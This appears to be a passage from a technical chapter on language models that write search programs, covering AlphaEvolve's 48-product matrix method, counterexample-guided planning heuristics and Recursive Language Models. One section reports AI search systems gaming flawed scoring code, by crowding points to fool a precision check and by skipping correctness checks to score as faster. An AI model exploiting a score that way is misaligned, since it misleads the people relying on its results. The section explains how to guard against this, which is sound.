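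A method of this kind is a list of products. Each product is a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix times a weighted sum of entries from the second, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of these products. Finding a method with 48 products means finding weights that satisfy 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations. A computer can check a proposed set of weights exactly, but there are far too many sets to try them all.

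AlphaEvolve used the model to look for a better search program, and that program found the 48 products. AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that begins with random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error. The model edited this program, changing, for example, how it chose the initial weights and how it measured the error. The scoring code ran each new version from several random starting points and recorded the smallest number of products for which it found a solution.

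The method uses about 2% fewer multiplications than Strassen's for each 4 × 4 product, and the reduction grows when a program treats a large matrix as a 4 × 4 arrangement of blocks and applies the method again within each block. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, five levels of this give (48/49)⁵ ≈ 0.90, or 10% fewer multiplications. That doesn't necessarily make it the fastest method in practice, because additions and memory access also take time. A 1970 method by Abraham Waksman needs only 46 multiplications rather than 48, but it can't be applied to blocks in the same way because it relies on ab being equal to ba, which is true of numbers but not of blocks.

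### Programs that exploit the score

An evolutionary search readily finds mistakes in its scoring code. If one program in 10,000 gets a high score through a mistake, someone who tries 25 programs will probably not see one, but a search that tries 100,000 will find about ten. These programs will rank at the top of the store, so the search will choose them as parents.

The mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 math problems. One was to arrange points so that each had four others at the same distance from it. The scoring code accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve placed many of the points in almost the same location, where the code could no longer tell their distances apart, and so got a high score without solving the problem. Tao, who described the case in November 2025, recommended exact arithmetic, or calculations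 that track the largest possible rounding error.

The Game of 24 has the opposite problem, since an exact comparison there rejects a correct answer. Accepting any result within a billionth of 24 would be safe, because four whole numbers up to 13 can't produce a wrong result that close. In the geometry problem, the search can move the points by any amount, so it can exploit any tolerance.

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, had a similar problem in February 2025 with a system that rewrote programs to run faster on graphics chips. The company announced large speed gains, then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the check for correct results. This did not require any intent to deceive, because the system kept whichever programs scored well, and programs that skipped the work ran faster.

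### Counterexamples in place of scores

A score shows that a program is bad but not what is wrong with it. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) argue in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* that this is why systems that rely on scores need so many candidates. Their method instead shows the model a specific failure.

They asked for heuristics good enough for *hill climbing*, which always moves to a state with a lower estimate and never goes back. Hill climbing gets stuck if no successor has a lower estimate. A heuristic is *direct* if this never happens in any state that hill climbing could reach. With a direct heuristic, the estimate falls at every step, so the program can't visit a state twice. Since the number of states is finite, the program must reach the goal.

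In one Blocksworld task, block A is on B, block C is on D, and the goal is to swap A and C. The model's first heuristic added 2 for each misplaced block, subtracted 1 if the arm was holding a block, and added 2 if the held block's destination was not free. The starting state scored 2 + 2 = 4. Picking up C, whose destination was still under A, raised the score to 4 − 1 + 2 = 5. Picking up A, the only other move, also gave 5. Neither move lowered the score, so hill climbing stopped immediately. The checking program sent the model this state with its successors and their scores. The final heuristic also added 2 at the start because A and C were blocking each other. The starting state scored 6, and picking up either block lowered the score to 5.

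This method needed 3.4 candidates per domain on average. Pereira and colleagues compared it with 25 independent candidates from the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and with a loop in which the model's only feedback was which task had failed and how many states the search had examined.

| How the heuristic was produced | Solved with best-first search (of 900) | Solved with hill climbing (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
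| Best of 25 independent candidates | 573 | 430 |
| Loop with numeric feedback | 573 | 412 |
| Loop with counterexamples | – | 623 |

Numeric feedback did no better than plain sampling, though it may have used less compute because the loop produced at most 11 candidates per run. Counterexamples helped much more. The comparison doesn't settle whether AlphaEvolve is better than plain sampling, because the loop was short and didn't store programs or select parents. But it suggests that the kind of feedback can matter more than the number of attempts.

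Pereira and colleagues also report that checking candidates took 10.75 minutes per domain, compared with 206.25 hours for the earlier method, a reduction of more than a thousandfold. But 206.25 hours is exactly how long 25 candidates would take on 99 tasks if every run lasted the full five minutes allowed. The figure therefore seems to be an upper limit rather than a measurement, and the true saving is probably smaller.

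The program checks the property only on small training tasks, and if it finds no violation within 30 seconds, it assumes there is none. The heuristics still worked well on larger tasks. In 2,700 test runs, hill climbing got stuck only once, and all the other failures came from the five-minute time limit.

### Recursive Language Models

In the designs above, the model finishes writing before the final program starts work. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab instead had the model write code during the task, to let it handle inputs much longer than its context window.

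```
R1  text = the whole input, stored as a variable
R2  repeat:
R3      code = model(question, length of text, earlier code and results)
R4      result = run(code)        # the code may call a model on part of text
R5      if the code gives a final answer: return it
```

At R3, the input is stored in a variable, and the model can read it only through code. The model is given the variable's length, say eight million characters, and can write code to print the first thousand, search for a name or split the text into parts. It can also write a loop that calls a model on each part and collects the replies. The eight-page summary program in the previous section used the same kind of loop, but a person wrote it.

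One test, OOLONG, uses long lists of entries and asks, for example, which kind of question is the most common. Keyword searches don't help because classifying an entry requires understanding it. GPT-5 scored 44% when it read the list directly and about 56% as a Recursive Language Model. In a harder version, which asks for all pairs of entries that meet some condition, the same change raised its score from almost zero to 58%.

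Another test required facts from a collection of 1,000 documents containing 6 to 11 million tokens, far more than GPT-5 can read at once. The recursive version answered about 91% of the questions at an average cost of $0.99. Reading the whole collection with the cheaper GPT-5 mini would have cost $1.50 to $2.75, if its context window had been large enough. The recursive version saved money by using code to find the relevant documents, so no model had to read the rest. But costs varied widely between runs because the model sometimes kept making calls to check an answer it already had. On short inputs, reading the text directly could work better.

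The model is in control here, but it writes its decisions into a program instead of making them one step at a time, as it would in an agent loop. Once it has written a loop over the parts, the code will process every one, as in the eight-page program. The replies can still be wrong, and the program checks them only if the model has written a check into it.

| Question | Thought of Search | AlphaEvolve | Recursive Language Model |
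|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next step? | Code, in a fixed search order | Code chooses the parents; the model writes the edits | The model, by writing code |
| Where is the state kept? | In the search program | In the store of programs | In variables and in the record of earlier code |
| Who judges progress? | The goal test that the model wrote | Scoring code that the user supplies | The model |
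| What does a backtrack restore? | An exact copy of an earlier state | An earlier program with its score | Nothing automatically, though the input stays available |
| Who decides to stop? | Code, at the goal or when no states remain | The budget or the user | The model |

### Problems that code cannot express

Thought of Search needs a problem whose legal steps and goal can be written as a short program. Crosswords only partly qualify, because code can check that two words have the same letter where they cross but can't tell whether a word fits its clue, so Katz and colleagues supplied the possible answers. For a web shop, nobody outside the company can write a successor function that predicts what the server will do after a click.

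AlphaEvolve doesn't need a list of legal steps, but it needs code that can calculate a score thousands of times. This suits matrix multiplication, where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For an essay or a business plan, the score would have to come from a judge, and an evolutionary search would exploit the judge's errors just as it exploits errors in scoring code. The method of Pereira and colleagues is stricter because it requires a property whose violations a program can find and show to the model.

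A Recursive Language Model has the weakest requirement, which is that code can divide the input and combine the results. The model can handle the parts that depend on meaning. This design can therefore handle questions that neither of the others can, but it lacks what made them reliable, an exact check on the model's replies before they are used in the final answer. Dividing the input can also lose information. If a contract defines a term on page 2 and uses it on page 300, a call that sees only page 300 may misread the term unless the model included the definition in that call.
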